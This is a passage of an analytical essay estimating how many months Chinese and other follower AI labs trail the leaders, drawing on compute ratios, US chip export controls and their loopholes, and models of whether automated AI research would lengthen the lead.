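| 2-fold | 10 | 6.3 months | 12.0 months |
| 3-fold | 15 | 5.3 months | 10.2 months |
| 10-fold | 50 | 3.7 months | 7.1 months |
| 50-fold | 250 | 2.6 months | 5.0 months |

The first row uses the low estimate from *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, for a fixed model size and amount of data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates, all between about threefold and fourfold. Ho's interval covers a 25-fold range, but the longest lag it implies is only 2.4 times the shortest.

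The lag at g = 50 is probably too short. Some methods save more compute the more of it a developer uses, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. Part of measured software progress may therefore come from growth in compute, and multiplying the two rates would count that part twice.

Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. With g = 50, a seven-month lag implies a remaining disadvantage of almost tenfold. If the Chinese developers had a tenth of the leaders' compute, copying would have saved them almost nothing. With g = 10, the same lag implies a remaining disadvantage of 3.8-fold, and under the same assumption copying would have cut their compute needs by a factor of 2.6. The formula can reproduce the observed lag with either value of g, so the match is weak evidence for any one set of values.

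### How unequal the laboratories are

MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI compared these accounts with estimates for Anthropic based on press reports. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
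| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |

If the two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, kept spending at the same rate for the rest of the year, they spent about $620 million on compute between them, and Anthropic spent 11 times as much. Comparing Anthropic with each company separately is more useful, because a follower has to catch up with its own budget. For research and training, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much as Z.ai and 22 times as much as MiniMax. With E = 3 and g = 50, those ratios give lags of four months for Z.ai and six months for MiniMax. Spending is only a rough guide to compute, because the companies may pay different prices for it.

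Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates compute directly, in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. These are its central estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 |

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total computing power at roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic used combined. American export controls are one cause of the shortage.

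### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes that two developers with equal effective compute have equally capable models. It holds however steeply capability rises with effective compute. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) models a developer that spends a fixed $1,000 on training while the leader's budget grows exponentially. The leader pulls ahead at first, but extra compute brings diminishing returns, and the difference in the models' prediction errors eventually shrinks. The poorer developer could still be falling further behind in months while that happens, since its effective compute grows more slowly, but the delay would matter less.

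There is some evidence that capability and compute rise together. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compares OpenAI's total research compute from 2018 to 2025 with the length of task its models complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. The two grew at nearly the same rate. However, any two quantities that grow steadily will look related, and the data cover only one company.

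Individual models fit less well. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training for a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Explaining GPT-5's capability by saying that better software raised its effective compute is partly circular, because effective compute is partly inferred from capability. Having chips also doesn't guarantee a place at the frontier. Google had about nine tenths of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, which would give a lag of less than a month, but its best public model in August 2026 was five to six months behind. Its release schedule explains much of that gap, and its compute could have been well below the central estimate.

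A second assumption is that R stays constant. In an April 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho tentatively guessed that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese laboratories had not changed much, though the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. He expected huge new American data centres to widen it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was spending almost $40 billion a year on compute by the third quarter of 2026, and its spending was growing fourfold annually. A follower has to grow just as fast to keep R constant. Suppose R starts at 10 and the leader's compute grows fivefold a year while the follower's grows threefold. After two years R is about 28. With E = 3 and g = 50 for the leader, the backward-looking gap has risen from 3.7 months to 6.8, and the forward-looking gap would be longer.

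The leading companies' computing power can't grow faster than the world's supply forever. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You supposes that two leading companies have 20% of the world's AI compute, and that their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples. They would have about 80% within five years, and after that their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's. If frontier training compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, g would fall from 50 to 25, and a follower that still had a tenth of the leader's compute would be 4.5 months behind instead of 3.7.

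The formula also treats the two developers' talent and data as equal, which they probably aren't, since the leading American companies pay researchers more and spend billions of dollars on data. If better staff and data make the leader's compute twice as productive, R is effectively 20 instead of 10. That adds about two months to the lag when g is 50 and almost four when g is 10. Estimates of g have the same problem. One of Ho's papers assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time, and a critic calculated that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower.

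### Experiments take most of the compute

Developers spend most of their research compute on work other than the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the share spent on the final runs of released models at 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models the companies never released.

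Experiments use so much compute because developers can't judge an idea from small tests alone. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many improvements look good at small scale but not at large scale. Suppose a leader can run 30 large tests a month and a follower three, and each has 60 ideas to try. The leader finishes in two months and the follower in 20. But if the follower learns which six ideas worked, it can test those in two months. A shortage of compute therefore greatly slows discovery, and copying helps a follower most when it replaces experiments.

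In principle this could cancel the whole disadvantage. If final runs take a tenth of the leader's research compute, a follower that could skip everything else would need only a tenth as much, so E would be 10. The accounts suggest that followers save far less than this. Z.ai devotes only a slightly larger share of its research compute to final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's share is higher, but about 40% of its final-run spending went on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, its share is about 12%. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle how much experimentation copying saves.

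### Equal models, unequal numbers

After training a model, a developer can use the same chips to run it. The number of copies it can run at once is roughly

copies = compute available for running the model / compute that one copy needs.

If two developers have the same model but the leader has ten times the compute, the leader might run a million copies while the follower runs 100,000. A job that takes all of the leader's copies a month, such as searching a country's software for flaws, would then take the follower ten months. So if the lead is meant to reflect how much work each side can do, it doesn't end when the follower has an equally good model. scaling01 makes the same point about a race or a war, where the number and quality of each side's chips would determine how many copies it could run and how fast. scaling01 also thinks that Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than the American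 models, which would widen the gap.

A developer could run a very large number of AI copies at once. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the company training GPT-4 could have run about 300,000 copies of it in parallel, each producing ten words a second. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI's compute could support about seven million digital workers, but a method based on the computing power of the human brain gives only about 100,000. Current models also can't do everything a human worker does, so a digital worker is not equivalent to a human one. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million agents running frontier models, or billions running efficient open models. A follower could make up some of its shortage of copies by running smaller models, if they are good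 enough for the job.

On the same full-year basis, Anthropic spent about 150 times as much as Z.ai on serving customers in 2025, an even larger gap than in research. Much of the gap exists because Z.ai had few paying customers. In an emergency, both companies could switch research chips to running models, which would bring the ratio closer to that of their total compute, about 18 to 1.

### Whether followers can make up a tenfold shortage

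Ho concludes that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't fully make up for the shortage. He considers three ways they might try: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. Each reduces the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. He sees no reason to expect labs with less compute to invent faster, because experiments take compute and most of the big advances came from OpenAI and Google. Copying helps both sides, and distillation probably reduces the compute a follower needs by less than a factor of ten.

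The best argument against this is that savings multiply. If distillation saves a factor of three, and skipping failed experiments and using chips more carefully each save a factor of two, together they save a factor of twelve. Scarcity also gives poorer laboratories a reason to try risky ideas for saving compute, which a leader might avoid because a failed training run would cost it many times more. Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip runs a model, so followers' models may now help them save compute. Ho would presumably answer that the leader can use most of these savings too, and that only the savings it can't use belong in E.

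Some estimates of how quickly followers can catch up are also much higher than Ho's tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an essay from a California institute that studies AI risk, looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. It finds that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in about seven to ten months, even without adding compute. These rates probably already include much of what followers gain by copying, so E should be close to 1 here.

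The main objection in the comments on LessWrong's copy of the essay is that inefficient models such as Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B inflate the result, because a model that wasted compute makes the next one to match it look like a big advance. The author replies that capability levels without those models also show rapid progress, and prefers the median estimate because outliers affect it less. Even at the 60-fold rate, a tenfold shortage would cause months of delay, so that rate supports a short lead more than parity.

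If E exceeded R, the formula would put the follower ahead. Copying and distillation alone would be very unlikely to achieve that, because they depend on what the leader has already built. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute would need to make a large discovery of its own and keep it from the leader. Ho doesn't rule this out, since reasoning models showed that a single idea can save a great deal of compute, but that idea came from OpenAI, a leading laboratory.

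## Semiconductor export controls and how far China trails

Chinese AI developers are short of computing power partly because the United States has deliberately limited their supply. Since October 2022, it has restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them. Supporters say these export controls lengthen the American lead. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, but nobody can observe how far they would have trailed without the controls.

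### What the United States restricts

The controls cover advanced chips, high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking tools and, since November 2026, the remote use of American chips in other countries.

American officials rate a chip by its total processing performance, which is how many trillion operations it does each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. A laboratory that can't get such chips can use more of a weaker chip, but it then needs more electricity and has more connections between chips to maintain. If it doesn't use more chips, it has to train smaller models or wait longer for each training run.

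High-bandwidth memory sits next to the processor and feeds it data. To write each token, a chip has to read all the weights the model uses for that token, so for a single user

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the weights read.

To generate each token for a single user, a chip must read all of the model's weights from memory. If the weights take up 40 gigabytes, an H100, which reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, can generate at most 84 tokens a second. The H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, has only about 15% of the H100's processing performance but reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can generate up to 100. The H20 is therefore much better for running models than for training them. The H100 regains its advantage when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can then read the weights once for all of them. Without fast memory, even a fast Chinese processor would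 spend much of its time waiting for data.

Restrictions on chipmaking tools work more slowly than restrictions on chips. The best machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and China can't buy them. Its chipmakers use older machines and print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and spoils more chips. This doesn't affect Chinese AI labs at first, but a few years later they can buy fewer Chinese chips than they otherwise could.

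Chinese companies could get around the export controls by renting. They could use Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet without importing any.

### The rules since 2022

| Date | American action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts chips that are both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips, and tools for making advanced chips | Nvidia sells China the A800 and H800, which have slower connections |
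| October 2023 | Drops the test of connection speed, so the A800 and H800 need licences too | Nvidia designs the H20 |
| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools | Chinese chipmakers fall back on stocks and domestic memory |
| April 2025 | Stops sales of the H20 | Washington reverses itself in July, and Beijing then discourages purchases |
| January 2026 | Opens the way to sales of the H200, which has six to seven times the H20's processing performance | Beijing blocks purchases |
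| November 2026 | Restricts remote use of American chips by Chinese companies | Nvidia asks its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries |

The delays between these rules gave Chinese companies time to buy advanced chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China only because the first rule allowed chips with slower connections. The chips kept working after the second rule banned further sales.

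The US government has also withdrawn rules. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

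The stated purpose of the newest US export rule is to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the limits on physical shipments of chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes export rules, but BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing this one. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written outside BIS.

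Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is a combined performance rating of 12 million, equivalent to 758 H100s, which news reports round to 750. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts it at 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

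This is a low threshold for a frontier laboratory. At 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to train DeepSeek's R1, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the operations it needed. A run ten times as large would take more than four years. A company could try to rent many small clusters instead, which would be less useful for one big training run but would work well for experiments. The rule partly addresses this by adding together data centres that share work over a network.

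A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts qualifying American companies. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable.

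### How much computing power China has

Dan Wang writes in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution) that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio for AI computing at about nine to one. In the previous section's formula, using nine instead of seven changes the expected lag by only about a month.

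These are national totals, split among several companies in each country. They would matter more directly if China pooled its chips in one project. Parrack considers that possibility, and the failure of export controls, as objections to his view that the United States has room to slow down.

Chinese factories supply a small part of the AI chips China needs. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The percentage would halve if Nvidia doubled its output and Huawei's stayed the same, so the drop doesn't mean Huawei will produce less in 2027.

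Huawei's individual chips are weaker as well. The specifications it announced in September 2025 for the Ascend 950, due in 2026, imply a rating of about 8,000, half the H100's and less than a quarter of the B200's. Huawei makes up for this by connecting very large numbers of chips into one system. China has plenty of cheap electricity, so it can tolerate the extra power consumption, but building larger systems doesn't increase the country's supply of chips.

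Smuggling has probably supplied China with a large number of chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, roughly the figure for an H100 with its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. The ChinaTalk estimate in the previous section puts China's total computing power at the equivalent of about 2.9 million H100s. Restricted chips could therefore make up a third of the total, though the two estimates may cover different dates and the smuggled chips may not all be H100s.

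The largest case Anthropic mentions is consistent with smuggling on that scale. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would be about 60,000 chips. American officials and journalists have reported that DeepSeek trained its latest model as of May 2026 on banned chips.

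Chinese companies could use American chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia. KIberblick, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to Moonshot's Kimi K3. The new rule on remote access followed suspicions about one supplier. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore, as suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips.

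### The case for the controls and the objections to it

The argument for export controls is that they leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power, that this delays or weakens their models, and that the laboratories can't quickly make up the difference by other means. Anthropic makes all three claims. In May 2026 it called the controls "incredibly successful" and argued that Chinese companies had stayed close only through talent, loopholes and distillation.

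Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and also buys a great deal of computing power, so it gains commercially in two ways if Chinese customers leave the market. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of a B300, one of Nvidia's newest chips, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later.

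Some of the evidence that chips are scarce in China comes from Chinese executives. Anthropic cites executives who name computing power as a main constraint, including one at a large cloud company who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Wang adds that researchers leave China for the United States partly because they get more computing power there. If Wang is right, the chip shortage also deprives Chinese laboratories of some of the people who might have found ways round it.

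Loopholes weaken export controls by letting Chinese laboratories rent or smuggle chips, though at greater expense and risk. Better enforcement would help only gradually, because the United States can't take back chips already in China. If those chips make up a third of China's computing power, losing them all at once would increase the American advantage by half but, by the same formula, lengthen China's lag by only one to two months.

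A more serious objection is that scarcity makes Chinese engineers better. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models with two to three trillion. Making models roughly three to four times smaller could offset several months of delay if training costs fell as much and American laboratories couldn't do the same. Anthropic and Anson Ho both reply that finding such improvements takes computing power, so the side with more chips should find more of them. Controls could still push some Chinese laboratories towards savings they would otherwise have neglected.

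The longest-term objection to export controls is that they build up China's chip industry. The latest restrictions limit China's access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to speed up its own chipmaking, according to experts cited by AFP in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026). Nvidia has long made a similar argument. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure, saying that they cost American companies sales and strengthened Chinese competitors. Nvidia's interest in selling more chips doesn't make the argument wrong.

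Anthropic answers that Beijing was already spending heavily on chips. Two of its main programmes, Made in China 2025 and a national investment fund, began years before the controls, and Chinese manufacturers still can't make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. Huawei's falling share of output supports Anthropic's argument. But Beijing's refusal to let companies buy the H200 suggests that it will accept slower AI development now to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers. American controls also guarantee those customers, without Beijing having to block the purchases itself.

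The risk that today's export controls will leave China with a complete chip supply chain of its own matters more the later transformative AI arrives. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. If that is right, a Chinese chip industry that becomes competitive in 2035 would be too late to shorten the first developer's lead. Someone who expects transformative AI to arrive in the 2040s should worry much more about this risk.

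The Chinese government publicly says that the United States uses national security as a pretext for holding back Chinese companies. Anthropic observes that the people in China who call the controls futile are mostly officials and state media, and suspects them of trying to influence American policy. If the controls had no effect, the Chinese government would have little reason to object to them.

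### The lag without controls

The effect of the controls is the difference between two lags:

effect = lag with controls − lag without controls.

Researchers can measure how far China trails under export controls, but not how far it would trail without them, and there is no useful period before the controls for comparison. The first rule came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, so every Chinese chatbot that has competed with an American one has done so under the controls. Epoch AI's measurements of the gap begin in 2023.

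It is tempting to suppose that without controls Chinese companies would have as many chips as American ones, but they would still have to pay for them. A laboratory's computing power is roughly

the smaller of (budget / price of a chip) and (chips it can get).

Export controls reduce the supply of chips to Chinese companies and raise the price by pushing customers onto the black market. Z.ai's budget is so small that even with unrestricted access to chips it would have had a small fraction of Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories lack the revenue and capital to compete. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are much richer, so the controls probably reduce their computing power more than that of the start-ups.

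Meta has plenty of chips but is not among the recent leaders on Epoch AI's index, so chips alone don't guarantee a place at the frontier. Some of China's lag would therefore probably remain if the controls were lifted. Beijing also caused some of the recent shortage, since Chinese companies could have bought H200s in 2026 if their own government had let them.

No one can observe how far China would trail without the controls, so people can read almost any gap as support for their policy. In July, two months after praising the controls, Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation and called for tighter controls, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because controls could slow China while distillation speeds it up. But if people treat a wide gap as evidence that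 controls work and a narrow one as evidence that they need tightening, the size of the gap alone can't count against the controls. A week later, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) said the same Chinese advances had left American AI policy at a crossroads.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. Separating the two would show how much capability perfect enforcement could take away. Of the American sources, they single out distillation because its effect is plausibly large and it is comparatively easy to stop.

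The available estimates in months answer different questions, and none of them isolates the effect of the present controls.

| Estimate | Chinese lag | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Frequency | 6 to 9 months | As of November 2026 |
| Ahmed | up to 9 months | Tighter chip rules and a crackdown on distillation |
| Anthropic, unfavourable scenario | a few months | 2028, with looser controls and open loopholes |
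| Anthropic, favourable scenario | 12 to 24 months | 2028, with loopholes closed and distillation disrupted |

Anthropic's scenarios imply that American policy could make a difference of roughly nine months to almost two years. But the scenarios change chip controls and distillation together, and Anthropic does not calculate their effects separately.

The previous section's formula allows a rough estimate of how much stricter export controls and an end to copying and distillation would each add to the lead, if effective compute grows between 10-fold and 50-fold a year. Anthropic cites a study in which stricter controls would give the United States about 11 times China's computing power. That would add about a month at most to the lead implied by Parrack's nine-to-one ratio, or 1.4 to 2.4 months to the lead implied by Wang's seven-to-one ratio. If copying and distillation let Chinese laboratories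 manage with a third of the computing power they would otherwise need, ending both would add 3.4 to 5.7 months.

If both happened, the total lag would be 7 to 12.5 months, so the low end of Anthropic's forecast is reachable on favourable assumptions. A constant 24-month lag would require at least a hundredfold advantage. Anthropic expects the advantage to grow, which could raise the lag above these figures, but its upper estimate looks very optimistic for 2028.

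By the same calculation, the controls already in force account for two to four months of China's present lag if Chinese laboratories would have had twice as much computing power without them. If they would have had four times as much, the controls account for four to seven months, which could be nearly the whole lag. Which estimate is right depends on how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, and that can't be determined from their financial accounts.

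### Delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

In late November 2026, Reuters published the most specific evidence so far that tighter restrictions delay particular models, citing anonymous sources familiar with the matter.

After missing its November date for GLM-5.5, Z.ai hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year. One source said the new chip rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

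The rule is very unlikely to have caused the missed November date, because it took effect on the 19th and gave existing data centres 90 days. The further delay to 2027 is a prediction.

Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers, so the rule threatens it more directly. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. It expects the six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Sources told Reuters that K4 might then not come out until mid-2027 and that Chinese data centres couldn't fill the shortfall (陳, 2026, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*, a summary on the Taiwanese news site Yam).

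If Moonshot did the same amount of work for each model, losing about half its computing power should double the interval. If it could also use the extra time to find methods that need less computing power, it would have to lose more than half for the interval to double.

The delay would increase Moonshot's average lag by less than its own length. Kimi K3 was about five months behind the frontier at its release. If each new model is also five months behind when it comes out and Moonshot releases one every six months, its lag grows from five months to 11 before the next release and averages eight. If it releases one every year instead, the lag grows from five months to 17 and averages 11. Doubling the interval therefore adds three months to the average. China's overall lag would grow less if Alibaba or DeepSeek released something better in the meantime.

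陳 reports that Moonshot has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At the late-October price, that sum would have rented about 2,200 B300s for a year, more than six times the number of B200s that the rule allows without a licence. The company has since rented more capacity in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. Renting in Europe avoids the rule only partly at best, because the threshold applies worldwide. Moonshot has also begun distilling models from Google and Meta, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use. In July it denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

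The day after the Reuters report, Ahmed warned that China could fall up to nine months behind. According to 陳's summary, the Reuters report gives delays for individual models but doesn't forecast the overall gap. Two weeks before Ahmed's warning, Wang had already given nine months as the upper end of a range for the American lead at the time. A nine-month gap would not be a dramatic change, since China may already have been that far behind by early December.

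Larger Chinese companies report delays too. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late and that development would slow, while Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly for a year and return to its earlier pace in 2028. Wei Sun of the research firm Counterpoint attributes the delays to American chip restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Tencent and Alibaba have more money than Moonshot or Z.ai, so their troubles are better evidence of a chip shortage.

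How long the delays last depends on whether Washington keeps to its rule. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group contrasts strict enforcement with a transactional approach, in which Washington bargains over the controls with China, and considers a middle path more likely than either. Washington banned the H20 and then permitted it again within a few months of 2025, and a similar reversal now could restore Moonshot's access to its overseas chips before K4 is due.

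## Whether AI that does AI research would widen the lead

The estimates of China's lag in the last two sections assume that people still do most AI research. If AI systems did the work of AI researchers and engineers (research automation), the first developer to achieve this could pull far ahead in capability, though its lead in months would not necessarily grow.

### Calendar time and capability

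Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its only rival and both progress at the ordinary pace. On 1 January the leader automates its research and starts making five months of ordinary progress every month. The follower reaches the same point on 1 July and also speeds up fivefold. The table shows how far each developer is past that point, in months of ordinary progress.

| Date | Leader's position | Follower's position | Capability gap (ordinary months) | Calendar gap (months) |
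|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 0 | −6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 April | 15 | −3 | 18 | 6 |
| 1 July | 30 | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| 1 January, a year later | 60 | 30 | 30 | 6 |

When the follower automates its research, the leader is 30 months of ordinary progress ahead. The follower still needs only six months to reach the leader's July position, because it now moves five times as fast too. As long as the follower repeats the leader's path after a fixed delay,

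capability gap = calendar gap × leader's average speed over that period.

The capability gap is how much better the leader's systems are, which affects how much power they might give it. The calendar gap determines how long the leader could pause before losing its lead. A leader that paused on 1 July would have no lead left by 1 January, the same six months it would have had before automation.

The calendar gap would grow only if the follower sped up less than the leader did. If the follower never automated its research, it would need 30 months from 1 July to reach the position the leader held on that date.

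### Kokotajlo's argument and its flaw

In the 2019 essay on leads and "soft takeoff", which AI Impacts republished, Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more, even if AI progress resembled a much faster Industrial Revolution. He argued that a project could do this without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which critics had told him was impossible. His reasoning was that every project can use all the public innovations plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secret innovations is ahead of each rival, even if the rivals together discover far more.

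The argument also depends on the leader keeping its secrets for long enough. Kokotajlo claimed that leaks and spying would not speed up along with research, because companies would still consist of people. He also thought a leading project could run on investors' money for about five years without selling its innovations. In his scenario, the top companies "go quiet" and a one-year lead shrinks to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but his own multipliers of 10 to 100 give only 5 to 50 years. His argument required about 30 years, so the corrected range makes his conclusion much less secure.

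Kokotajlo's bigger mistake was to overlook how faster progress shortens leads. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). Suppose the leader has 300 secret ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a month, 90 of them from public sources. The lead is three months. Then everyone's research speeds up tenfold. If the rival now gains 1,000 ideas a month and the leader gains 1,020, the lead grows to 320 ideas after a month, but the rival can gain that many in about ten days.

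Kokotajlo compares the two developers to identical cars entering a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars at once, the distance grows only slightly and the delay in seconds becomes much shorter. In the fivefold example above, each developer speeds up only when it reaches a certain point, as the cars do without the wind. Public research, or AI tools that everyone can buy, would speed up both developers at once, as the wind does.

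Kokotajlo concluded that a leader responsible for only a small share of general progress would find it very hard to stay years ahead. But he thought that 30% or so of the strategically relevant research, held by one company at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, would probably be enough. The lead therefore depends mainly on how much of the speed-up the leader could produce alone and keep from others.

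### Whether progress would keep accelerating

The fivefold speed-up in the example is close to a guess in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson's 2025 analysis for Forethought. They estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months, and suggest that automating all the research might reduce this to one or two months. They expect that within a few years, the chips used to train a frontier model will be able to run many millions of copies of it. But the first automated researchers might be slow. If they needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

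Progress might then go on accelerating without any new chips, which Eth and Davidson call a software intelligence explosion. Better software gives a developer more and better AI researchers, who improve the software further. Working against this, researchers find the easy improvements first. The outcome depends on r, the number of times software capability doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as large a workforce is available to do it, so

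time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) / 2.

If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing. If r is 1, the pace stays constant. If r is 3 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take about 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would take less than three months in total, so some physical limit would have to slow progress before then.

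To apply the same model to a race, suppose a follower has as many chips as the leader, automates its research a month later, and copies nothing from the leader. The table shows the ratio of the leader's software capability to the follower's, with time measured from the date the leader automated its research.

| r | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
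| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 14.5 |

The leader is a month ahead in every case. When r is below 1, its advantage in capability shrinks to about 1.2 times after a year. When r is well above 1, a one-month lead could become a very large advantage within weeks.

Unequal computing power could also lengthen the calendar gap. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could run only a tenth as many AI researchers, so in this simple model each of its doublings would take ten times as long. With r at 3, the leader would improve its software a thousandfold in about 80 days, and the follower would do so about two years later. That is surely an overestimate, because ten times as many researchers would duplicate some of one another's work and because the follower would copy the leader. But before automation, a tenfold shortage of compute set a follower back only months, so unequal compute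 is the most plausible way for research automation to lengthen the lead.

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is between 1 and 4. Much of their evidence comes from estimates by Epoch AI, which used the number of published researchers as a measure of effort in image recognition and found a value of 1.4, with a 90% interval from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in four other areas ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson adjust these figures upwards because they omit improvements made after a model's main training and entirely new capabilities. They think accounting for each omission could raise r by up to a factor of two. These adjustments are judgements, and without them the evidence is compatible with a fizzle.

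The estimates also come from years when researchers had more and more compute, and Gundlach and colleagues found that some of the best methods depend on it. With a fixed supply of chips, r could be lower than these estimates.

Eth and Davidson consider two further obstacles. Fixed compute limits how many experiments a developer can run at once, and training each new model might take months. If AI does a share s of the research work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before,

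overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k).

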